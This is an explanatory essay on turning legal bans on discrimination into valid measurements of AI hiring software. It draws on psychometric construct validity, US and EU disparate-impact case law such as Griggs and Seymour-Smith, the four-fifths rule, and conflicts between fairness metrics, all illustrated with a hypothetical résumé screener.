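# Turning legal requirements into valid measurements of AI system behavior

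## What does it mean to measure whether an AI system obeys the law?

Laws that apply to AI systems mostly state their requirements in words. They forbid discrimination, or they demand accuracy, privacy or neutrality. The companies that build these systems and the auditors who check them report numbers, such as error rates, ratios between groups and scores on standard tests. Anyone who accepts such a number as evidence of compliance assumes that it reflects the property the law names. Psychologists have studied this kind of assumption since the 1950s because intelligence and anxiety, like the properties these laws name, can't be observed directly. Their theory of construct validity covers the evidence needed to treat a test score as a measure of a property such as anxiety or discrimination.

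Suppose a vendor sells software that reads résumés and gives each applicant a mark from 0 to 100, and employers interview the applicants with the highest marks. To test the software for bias, the vendor takes 500 real résumés and makes two copies of each that differ only in the name at the top, with one name common among white Americans and the other among Black Americans. In 490 of the 500 pairs, the two copies get marks within one point of each other. The vendor reports a score of 98 percent and asks a public official to accept it as proof that the product complies with a ban on discrimination in hiring.

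Discrimination is what psychologists call a construct, an abstract property that people can only infer from what they observe. Its operationalization is the procedure that turns it into something countable, which here means making the pairs and comparing the marks. The metric is the formula, matching pairs divided by all pairs. If the vendor published the 500 pairs and the scoring rule so that rival products could be tested the same way, the result would be a benchmark. The official can question any of these, asking for example why the test uses names, why it covers only two groups, or why the cutoff is one point.

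### From a word in a statute to a score

Some of those disagreements are about what discrimination means and others are about how good the test is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate the two kinds using four levels adapted from a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which also specifies what observable things would reveal the property. Measurement instruments are the tools used to measure it, such as scoring rules and instructions for human annotators. The measurements are the values these tools produce.

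In the hiring case, the statute's word "discrimination" is the background concept. A regulator's guidance can supply the systematized concept if it specifies which groups to compare, on what outcome, and how large a gap matters. The benchmark is an instrument and the 98 percent is a measurement. This mapping is approximate, since a statute with a good definitions clause already narrows the concept somewhat, and guidance may be far too general to define anything countable.

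Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. They first pick the groups: women, people over 40, and people with disabilities. They then list linguistic patterns that mark such text, like equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the total as the sum of the occurrences. They choose annotators and write their instructions only after this definition is set. A disabled reader might object that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The reader needs no programming knowledge to raise this objection because it concerns the definition. If a bug drops one pattern from the sum, the fault is in the instrument, and it takes an engineer to find it.

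Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip the second level and jump straight from a word to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. A vendor who makes the same jump with a legal term builds a legal interpretation into a scoring rule, where applicants, legislators and quite possibly the official will never see it.

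### A repeatable test can measure the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and an official would want to check it before asking what a score means. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though nobody's teaching changes that much in a year. Bias tests for language models can be unreliable too. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) points to some evidence that a model's bias score shifts when testers reword the instruction that introduces the same test items.

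A test can give a steady score and still be worthless for judging whether a system obeys the law. Suppose the screener rejects every applicant whose résumé shows a career gap of more than a year and passes everyone else. Among 50 women and 50 men, 20 of the women and 5 of the men have such a gap, so the screener passes 60 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men. The vendor then runs the paired test, giving each résumé a woman's name in one copy and a man's name in the other. Both copies have the same career history, so they get the same result and the test returns 100 percent. It would do so every time, with or without the gap rule. The test is therefore perfectly reliable, but it cannot help the official determine whether the rule is unlawful, which may depend on the employer's reasons for it.

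More data does not remove systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from systematic error. Each ruler reading of a person's height equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors center on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles gives a very stable but wrong answer, with a larger error for men. AI tests can also be reliable without being valid. As an extreme case, Van der Wal and colleagues note that a bias measure made of copies of a single item would show perfect internal consistency.

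### How psychologists came to ask what a score means

For a long time, testers judged a test's validity by its correlation with an outside criterion, such as school grades for an intelligence test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to validate a test when no criterion is good enough. The paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee set up to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

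"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X could equally measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety interpretation. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. Confidence in the anxiety interpretation comes from the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

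An official judging the screener is in the same position as the investigator with test X. The official has no set of products that everyone agrees are discriminatory or non-discriminatory, and so cannot use one to check a new bias test. Cronbach and Meehl did not think this hopeless. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It then proved more regular than touch, physicists worked out why, and people stopped treating touch as the criterion. A new measure can replace the crude judgments that first gave people reason to trust it. However, the thermometer had a physical theory behind it, and there is no comparable theory of discrimination.

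Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they take on it, not to the test itself. On this view, the name test can be called valid only as evidence of something specific, for a specific decision. Messick also named two ways an interpretation can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow, as the name test is when it misses the gap rule. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something extraneous affects the scores. For example, a student who already knows the passage in a reading exam scores too high, and so would a screener whose developers had practiced on the 500 test résumés.

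Under the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, validity likewise concerns "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Some people still call the test itself valid, and in June 2026 Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *The argument-based approach to validity*, corrected health researchers who call for a "valid measure". Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people say it means and whether they should use it in a given way. The objection is persuasive for regulators because a score might accurately measure name bias and still be a bad basis for licensing a product. Evidence that the score is accurate will not settle whether to use it for licensing.

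### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to computer science and sorted the evidence into seven kinds.

| Kind | Question | For the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measure and its results look plausible? | A recruiter reads some pairs and finds the résumés and marks believable. |
| Content | Does the operationalization cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A test that varies only names leaves out career gaps, addresses and disability. |
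| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct? | Products that do well on the name test should do well on an established test of a different design. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up some other construct? | A screener that gives nearly everyone the same mark would pass, so a high score may only reflect crude marking. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts outside the test? | Products with low scores should draw more complaints from rejected applicants. |
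| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what people already have good reason to believe? | A screener that learned from the records of a firm known to have discriminated should do worse than others. |
| Consequential | What follows when people act on the scores? | Vendors may teach their products to ignore names and change nothing else. |

Legal terms cause the most difficulty with content evidence. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, one with several conflicting meanings that data cannot reconcile. Treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike are different ideals, and a formula for the second will look defective to anyone who holds the first. Some traditions of measurement therefore require everybody to agree on one meaning before measurement begins. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that testers state which meaning they have chosen. For a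 legal term, testers must also choose a meaning that the law recognizes.

Convergent evidence can mislead. Scores that predict crime from arrest records will tend to agree with each other because they share the same flaw. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

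An American health-care case, which Jacobs and Wallach take from Obermeyer and colleagues, illustrates the other kinds of evidence. Hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted future costs instead. In one such system, only 18 percent of the patients it picked were Black, the reverse of what the known differences in health would suggest (discriminant evidence). Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were also not equally healthy (predictive evidence). Black patients had incurred very different costs in the past from white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. Checking how accurately the software predicted costs would not have revealed these problems.

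### From test responses to a decision

A list of seven kinds of evidence doesn't show an official where to start. From the 1990s onward, Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, addressed this by treating validity as an argument. In his method, evaluators write down each inference between the test and the decision, then look for evidence on each, starting with the most doubtful. The primer *Validation of educational assessments* describes these inferences for exams. An examiner scores a performance, infers from the combined scores how the person would perform in the test setting generally, infers from that how they would perform in real life, and bases a decision on the result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the method to AI benchmarks. It borrows Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, since one failed inference may undermine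 the conclusion however sound the others are.

The first step in the argument about the screener, from the observed scores to the 98 percent figure, already has a flaw. If the software took exactly one point off every copy with a Black-associated name, all 500 pairs would still count as matching, even though one point can decide who gets an interview.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalizing from these 500 pairs to all similar pairs: the developers have not used the test items to build the system, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. If all three hold, ordinary statistics gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way.

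The third step is to infer from test résumés how the product will behave in use, with other employers, other jobs and applicants who write differently. Evidence from image recognition suggests caution. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, using the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet provides stronger support for claims about which model is better than for claims about how good any model is. Rankings are enough for engineers tracking progress, but a regulator with a pass mark relies on the absolute score, which did not carry over to the new pictures.

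The last step, which ends at the official's decision, goes from behavior to the legal concept. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a separate inference, from benchmark results to the general task the benchmarks represent. It rests mostly on conceptual argument, whereas the earlier steps rest on data. The size of the step depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions from an AI system's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is a short step to conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a very long one to conclude that it reasons like a human expert. By the same standard, the vendor has decent evidence that swapping these names rarely changes a mark by more than a point. To show that the product does not discriminate, the vendor would also need evidence about career gaps, other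 groups and real applicants. Doubling the test to 1,000 pairs would reduce the margin of error from about 1.2 points to 0.9, but it would not provide any of that evidence.

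## What does the law forbid when it forbids discrimination?

To judge the vendor's 98 percent, the official has to know what a ban on discrimination in hiring forbids. American and European laws both cover two kinds of conduct. An employer may not treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An employer also may not, without adequate justification, apply a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group. Americans call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact, while Europeans call them direct and indirect discrimination. The American and European terms don't match exactly, but under both systems a test can be good evidence about one kind of conduct and useless for the other.

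### Treatment because of a protected characteristic

Direct discrimination depends on cause, that is, on whether the applicant would have done better with a different race or sex. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a clear case from a British medical school in the 1980s. An employee wrote a program to select applicants and wanted it to choose as earlier human selectors had, but more consistently. To match their choices, the employee gave negative weights to being female and to being non-Caucasian. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated and concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

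The vendor's paired résumés are well suited to finding a weight like that if it works through names. They would miss a weight on postal codes, which an employer could use as a stand-in for ethnicity. In the United States, choosing a stand-in on purpose is still disparate treatment, but the claimant generally has to prove the purpose. The official would need evidence of why the developers chose the feature, which comparing marks cannot provide.

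The trait must also be one the law protects. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number contained a letter, as in 4A. An auditor could measure the price gap between 4 and 4A precisely and still have no evidence of discrimination, unless the letter correlated with ethnicity or another protected trait.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

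The American doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, where the case arose, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing those jobs well without a diploma. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because federal employment law also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" and the company could not show that either requirement was related to job performance.

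A 1989 ruling made such claims harder to win, and Congress responded in 1991 by writing the doctrine into the statute. A case now goes through three steps, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
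3. If the employer manages that, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Lawyers call the other practice a less discriminatory alternative. The screener with the career-gap rule passes 60 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men. Suppose the employer gave applicants with gaps a short skills test instead of rejecting them, and 12 of the 20 women and 3 of the 5 men passed. The overall pass rates would rise to 84 percent for women and 96 percent for men, and the difference would shrink from 30 points to 12. The claimant would still have to show that people selected this way do the job about as well, and the parties could dispute at length whether the test costs too much.

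In the European Union, Directive 2000/43, which covers race and ethnic origin, defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of one origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others. Parallel directives use the same phrase for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to rebut them or justify the rule objectively, by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary for reaching that aim. Intent is irrelevant, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. The necessity requirement is the European counterpart of the American less discriminatory alternative, but the European defendant has to justify the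 rule, whereas an American claimant has to identify the alternative.

Both legal systems assume that someone can identify the rule that causes the harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) note in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that a Hungarian case about public housing allowed a large system to be split into separate policies and each one judged. A machine-learning model that combines hundreds of features may be harder to divide this way. The American statute partly addresses this problem by letting a claimant treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This makes the disparity easier to attribute, but makes it harder to say what the employer should change.

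### Which elements a statistic can capture

The table sorts these elements by the kind of question each one raises.

| Element | Kind of question | For the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Worse treatment because of a protected trait | Causal | Would the same résumé get another mark under another name? |
| Comparison group | Value judgment | Should the count include all applicants or only qualified ones? |
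| Disparity | Statistical, with a value judgment about how much is too much | 60 percent of women pass and 90 percent of men. |
| The practice produces the disparity | Causal | Would the difference disappear without the career-gap rule? |
| Legitimate aim or business need | Value judgment | Is recent experience something this employer may insist on? |
| Suitability or job-relatedness | Causal and statistical | Do people with career gaps do the job worse? |
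| Necessity or a less discriminatory alternative | Causal, with a value judgment about acceptable cost | Would a skills test work as well, and is it worth the money? |

The most common fairness metrics, which compare outcomes between groups, address only the row on disparity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways they mislead. A model may favor a group for one feature and penalize it for another, so that the biases cancel and the groups' overall rates are equal. Or the rates may differ only because a legitimate, task-relevant feature, such as education, is more common in one group.

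Auditors often handle the second problem by comparing only people with the same education. At Duke Power, that would have been a serious mistake. The diploma rule excluded no men with diplomas, Black or white, so an audit that held education constant would have found no disparity from the rule that the Supreme Court struck down. The question in the case was whether education was a legitimate feature. An auditor can't settle that question by statistical adjustment, because adjusting for education assumes that it is legitimate, as the employer argued.

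### One set of figures and four courts

A British case shows how open to interpretation the legal wording is, even when everyone accepts the numbers. Nicole Seymour-Smith, a secretary, lost her job in May 1991 after 15 months. Since 1985, employees had needed two years' service before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. She and another dismissed worker, Laura Perez, argued that the rule discriminated indirectly against women, because women were less likely than men to stay in a job that long. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met the requirement.

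The same survey data support four descriptions of that gap. It is 8.5 percentage points. Women qualified at 0.89 times the rate of men, which is above the 0.8 warning line in an American rule of thumb. But 31.1 percent of women and 22.6 percent of men fell short, so women were 38 percent more likely to go unprotected. The Court of Appeal was struck that 370,000 fewer women qualified than one would have predicted.

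| Court | Was the gap large enough? | Was the rule justified? |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, 1994 | No | No, had it been necessary to decide |
| Court of Appeal, 1995 | Yes | No |
| European Court of Justice, 1999 | Apparently not in 1985, but a matter for the national court | A matter for the national court, under a looser test |
| House of Lords, 2000 | Yes, by three to two | Yes, according to the same three |

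The European Court of Justice considered three proposed thresholds for indirect discrimination in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). The two women who brought the case wanted anything more than a minimal difference to count, at least where the statistics covered the whole workforce over a long period. The European Commission proposed statistical significance, and the gap in this case would very probably be significant in a national labor survey. The British government wanted a markedly different impact. The court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could comply, and added that a smaller gap might also be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. It thought the 1985 figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference. Wachter and colleagues describe this as a ruling that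 the requirement was not indirect discrimination, but the judgment leaves that finding to the British courts.

The case then went back to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which decided it in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000). Both sides agreed that the relevant year was 1991, when the women lost their jobs. The gap had stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 points from 1985 to 1990 and was still 7.1 in 1991. Lord Nicholls, with two colleagues, considered this "borderline country" but could not dismiss a steady difference across Britain's entire workforce over seven years. Lord Slynn, with one colleague, replied that women had done slightly better relative to men in 1991 than in 1985, so it would be odd to find discrimination only in the later year.

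Lord Slynn's point has some force, but he treats each year as a separate measurement. Under the Luxembourg test, how long a gap lasts is part of the evidence, so a gap that proves little in its first year can prove more in its seventh. An auditor who examines a system on only one date cannot apply this test.

The women still lost, because the majority held that the two-year rule was lawful despite its considerable adverse impact on women. The High Court and the Court of Appeal had wanted proof that the rule increased employment, and there was none. The European judges asked only whether the government "could reasonably consider" the rule suitable for that aim, although they warned that mere generalizations would not be enough. Lord Nicholls found enough support in reports that small percentages of employers thought unfair-dismissal law might discourage hiring, and he held that six years was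 not too long for a government to wait and see. The result depended on how much latitude a government should have in social policy. An employer with a résumé screener could not count on the same latitude. In a case about a department store's pension scheme, the European judges had required the employer's measures to meet a real need of the business and to be appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

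### Groups, evidence and thresholds chosen case by case

Wachter and colleagues argue that this variation runs through European discrimination law and that lawmakers intended it. The directives are general because each member state must write them into its own law, and judges fill in the details according to the facts, the harm and the group's local history. Wachter and colleagues call the result "contextual equality" and conclude that no existing metric reliably captures the European concept, because software needs fixed rules and lawmakers deliberately set none.

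Their examples about the choice of groups are persuasive. The European judges rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. A court accepted figures for Bavaria alone in a case where the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. For an online job advertisement, the relevant population could be everyone who saw it, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. Combined traits raise another problem, because the judges in *Parris*, a case about a survivor's pension, held that a rule that discriminates neither by age nor by sexual orientation separately cannot discriminate through the two together. An auditor who found a gap only for older gay men would have trouble classifying it as discrimination under that ruling.

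The evidence courts rely on varies just as much. German men had to do military service and women did not, so when a German state gave preference to applicants who had served, the judges needed no statistics to see the disadvantage to women. In the pension case, *Bilka*, the store excluded part-time workers, most of whom were women, from its pension scheme. The store answered that 81.3 percent of its pensions went to women, who made up only 72 percent of its staff. Counting the people who benefited made the scheme look generous to women, but the judges looked at the people it excluded.

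Courts mostly describe the threshold in phrases such as "far more women than men". In the few cases with figures, judges found apparent discrimination where women made up 80, 87, 87.9 or 89 percent of the disadvantaged group. One Advocate General, an adviser to the court, thought that 60 percent would probably be too low, but the cases give no guidance on shares between 60 and 80 percent. Women's share of the disadvantaged group is also a different measure from the comparison of rates in *Seymour-Smith*. Women were 39 percent of the British workforce in 1985, so the rates in that case imply that they made up about 47 percent of the people who failed the two-year rule, which is far too low to count as discrimination by the standard of the part-time cases.

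Wachter and colleagues leave more room for measurement than their title suggests. They worry that an employer who is free to choose among metrics will pick the most flattering one, and that people rejected by software may never find out that they have a complaint. They therefore want companies to report one standard set of statistics comparing how groups fare among both the accepted and the rejected, after allowing for factors that a court considers reasonable. Judges would still decide what the statistics mean.

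### Can a legal concept be a construct?

Researchers can accept that discrimination depends on context and still measure it, if they state one reading of the law and defend it. Jacobs and Wallach take this approach to fairness in general. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have since done something similar themselves in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They read the aim of EU law as substantive equality, which means correcting existing disadvantage as well as treating people alike, and therefore recommend one family of metrics over another. Because they state that reading, a reader who disagrees knows which premise to dispute. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that courts, like computer scientists, often leave their normative assumptions unstated.

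Lawyers can object that only a court can say what discrimination requires, so a vendor's reading is only an opinion. Wachter and colleagues come close to this view when they write that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to settle such questions. Including regulators weakens the objection, because a regulator who publishes a definition gives auditors something to measure.

*Seymour-Smith* further weakens the claim that only courts can assess a disparity. By the final hearing the two sides had agreed on the yearly percentages of men and women with two years' service, so no court had to determine them. The judges disagreed about the word "considerably", which calls for a value judgment, and about how strong the government's evidence had to be that the rule would encourage hiring. Whether the rule did encourage hiring is a causal question, but how much proof to demand is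 a legal one. Lord Nicholls also held that a government whose rule turns out to hurt women must take reasonable steps to monitor it, and must be more diligent the greater the disparity. That duty would make no sense if only courts could assess a disparity.

The objection does hold for the verdict itself. No measurement can overrule a final court, because the court's decision is part of what makes a rule lawful or unlawful. Critics can say that the House of Lords reasoned badly, but they can't use better data to show that the two-year rule was unlawful in 1991. "Unlawful discrimination" is therefore a poor candidate for a construct in the psychologists' sense. Some of its elements are much better candidates, such as the disadvantage that a rule causes to a defined group, or how well a career gap predicts poor work.

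The vendor should therefore give the official a claim that can be measured. It could say that, among qualified applicants, women pass at no less than 95 percent of the men's rate, and explain why that population and threshold fit the law. The official can check the figure and dispute the explanation. "The screener does not discriminate" is a legal conclusion that a number alone cannot establish. A court may still reject the vendor's reading of the law later, as the European judges in effect did when they loosened the test of justification that two British courts had applied. Such a ruling would not change the measured pass rates, but the vendor would have to argue again for what they prove.

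## How is discrimination turned into a number, and do the numbers agree?

A vendor who tells the official that women pass at no less than 95 percent of the men's rate is comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favorable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors can choose from several other formulas, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software. Some of the disagreement comes from small samples, but much of the rest follows mathematically from the formulas themselves, so more data won't remove it.

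### Four-fifths and two standard deviations

Under the four-fifths rule, part of the employment guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, the agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Scherer, King and Mrkonich point out in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that the guidelines heavily qualify this rule. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines don't specify what to do when the ratio and a significance test disagree.

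American courts have mostly preferred the significance test. It assumes that both groups had the same chance of selection, then expresses the observed gap in units of the standard deviation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, s is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that a gap of "more than two or three standard deviations" would make it hard to believe that hiring was race-blind. Courts have since more often used 1.96 standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about one time in 20.

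| Applicants per group | Selected | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 | Adverse impact | Could easily be chance |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No adverse impact | Very unlikely to be chance |

With ten applicants per group, the ratio means very little. One more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. An employer who tossed a coin for each of the 20 applicants would fail the rule 56 percent of the time.

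The significance test has the opposite weakness. Even 7 selections against 3 would not reach 1.96 in the small firm, while a large enough employer will fail the test with almost any gap. Scherer and colleagues warn that a gap of half a percentage point may be significant in a data set with thousands of observations. That is true when selection is rare, but at selection rates near 50 percent, a gap that small would be significant only with about 77,000 applicants per group.

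In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court reversed a ruling for an employer that had relied on the four-fifths rule. The court also declined to require that a statistically significant gap be large enough to matter in practice, because it saw no principled way to apply such a requirement. Judges have indeed never agreed on what practical significance means. But without a size requirement, whether an employer has to defend a hiring test depends partly on how many people apply.

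An auditor can avoid choosing between the two by reporting the gap with its margin of error. For the large employer, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, so the gap is probably real and certainly small. For the small firm, it runs from 63 points against the second group to 23 points in its favor, which is too wide to support a conclusion. Large data sets have the same problem when auditors look at combinations such as older Black women, which contain few people. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to group size and show the smallest disparity the data could have detected, which would help an official tell a clean result from an uninformative one.

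When software scores applicants, the impact ratio depends on the cutoff the employer chooses. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If the cutoff admits half of group A, the impact ratio is 0.80. If it admits a tenth of group A, the ratio is 0.63, and if it admits one in a hundred, 0.50. Calegari, in *AI Fairness Compliance*, suggests computing the disparity at a grid of cutoffs and reporting the fraction of cutoffs at which it stays within a tolerance. The results at each cutoff are more useful than that fraction, since an employer who interviews only the top 1 percent learns nothing from good results at the middle cutoffs.

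### How a rule of thumb became a metric called "disparate impact"

Computer scientists often call the impact ratio "disparate impact", the name of the legal doctrine. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces this usage to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, which defined a data set as having disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or less. Under the guidelines, a low ratio is evidence that certain agencies will consider in employment cases, whereas under the 2015 definition it is enough to establish disparate impact in any kind of decision.

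The formula also changed. The guidelines compare each group with the group with the highest selection rate, but the 2015 definition compares a minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 60 percent of Asian applicants, 50 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. Under the guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 42/60, or 0.70, which is a warning sign. If white applicants are the majority, the 2015 formula gives 42/50, or 0.84, and the employer passes.

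Watkins and colleagues object most to what the metric omits from a legal case. Someone who claims that a fire department in Brooklyn hires too few women must first decide whether to compare its firefighters with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and cases have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population. The parties must also settle on a statistical test, and two respectable tests occasionally give different results. They must then address business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives, and the ratio helps with neither. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the metric is irrelevant to a court's finding. That is slightly too strong, because courts sometimes consider the raw size of a gap, but a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability.

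The metric spread through free and commercial software for checking AI systems. Watkins and colleagues examined seven of these toolkits and found that six suggested the 80 percent threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to error rates, although the guidelines give no basis for this. Watkins and colleagues counted at least 600,000 downloads in total, but more than half were of Fairlearn, the only toolkit that suggested no threshold. Still, they found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80 percent suggested by a rival toolkit.

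Several toolkits also offer a technique that alters the data until the ratio passes. US employment law forbids adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so some ways of repairing the ratio would be disparate treatment. Scherer and colleagues found no case that directly decides how far a designer may go to repair the ratio.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced its opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment-discrimination law, are unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive part of the 1978 guidelines. The threshold can remain in toolkits whatever happens to the rule.

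### One screener, several verdicts

The impact ratio doesn't account for who is qualified. Other metrics compare the software's decisions with each applicant's actual qualifications, assuming these are known. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. In group A, 500 are qualified, and the software selects 350 of them plus 150 unqualified people. In group B, 300 are qualified, and the software selects 210 of them plus 90 unqualified people.

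| Metric | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 30% | 13% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 70% | 70% |

The vendor can correctly say that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both. The screener would easily meet the 95 percent standard for qualified applicants. But a critic can also correctly point out that the impact ratio is 0.60 and that unqualified applicants from group A are selected more than twice as often as those from group B. The gap in selection rates is nine standard deviations, which is too large to plausibly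 attribute to chance.

These figures are tied together. Take a group of N applicants and let p be its base rate, the share who are qualified. The screener selects Np(1 − FNR) qualified people. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing by the N(1 − p) unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

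FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that fairness criteria can conflict. Groups A and B have the same predictive value and false negative rate, so only the first factor differs, at 500/500 for group A and 300/700 for group B. Group B's false positive rate is therefore three-sevenths of group A's 30 percent, or about 13 percent. The same counting shows that the selection rate equals p(1 − FNR)/PPV. When predictive values and false negative rates are equal, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, here 0.30/0.50. A screener with those two properties could satisfy the four-fifths rule only if at least 400 people in group B were qualified.

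The vendor could instead equalize the false positive rates by selecting 120 more unqualified people from group B. Both error rates would then be equal across the groups, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. But half the people selected from group B would be unqualified, compared with 30 percent in group A, and no additional qualified applicants from group B would get an interview.

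The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the screener never selects an unqualified person, because both false positive rates are then zero. Otherwise, the size of the conflict varies. With 450 qualified people in group B, for example, the false positive rates would be 30 and 25 percent and the impact ratio 0.90, which many regulators could accept.

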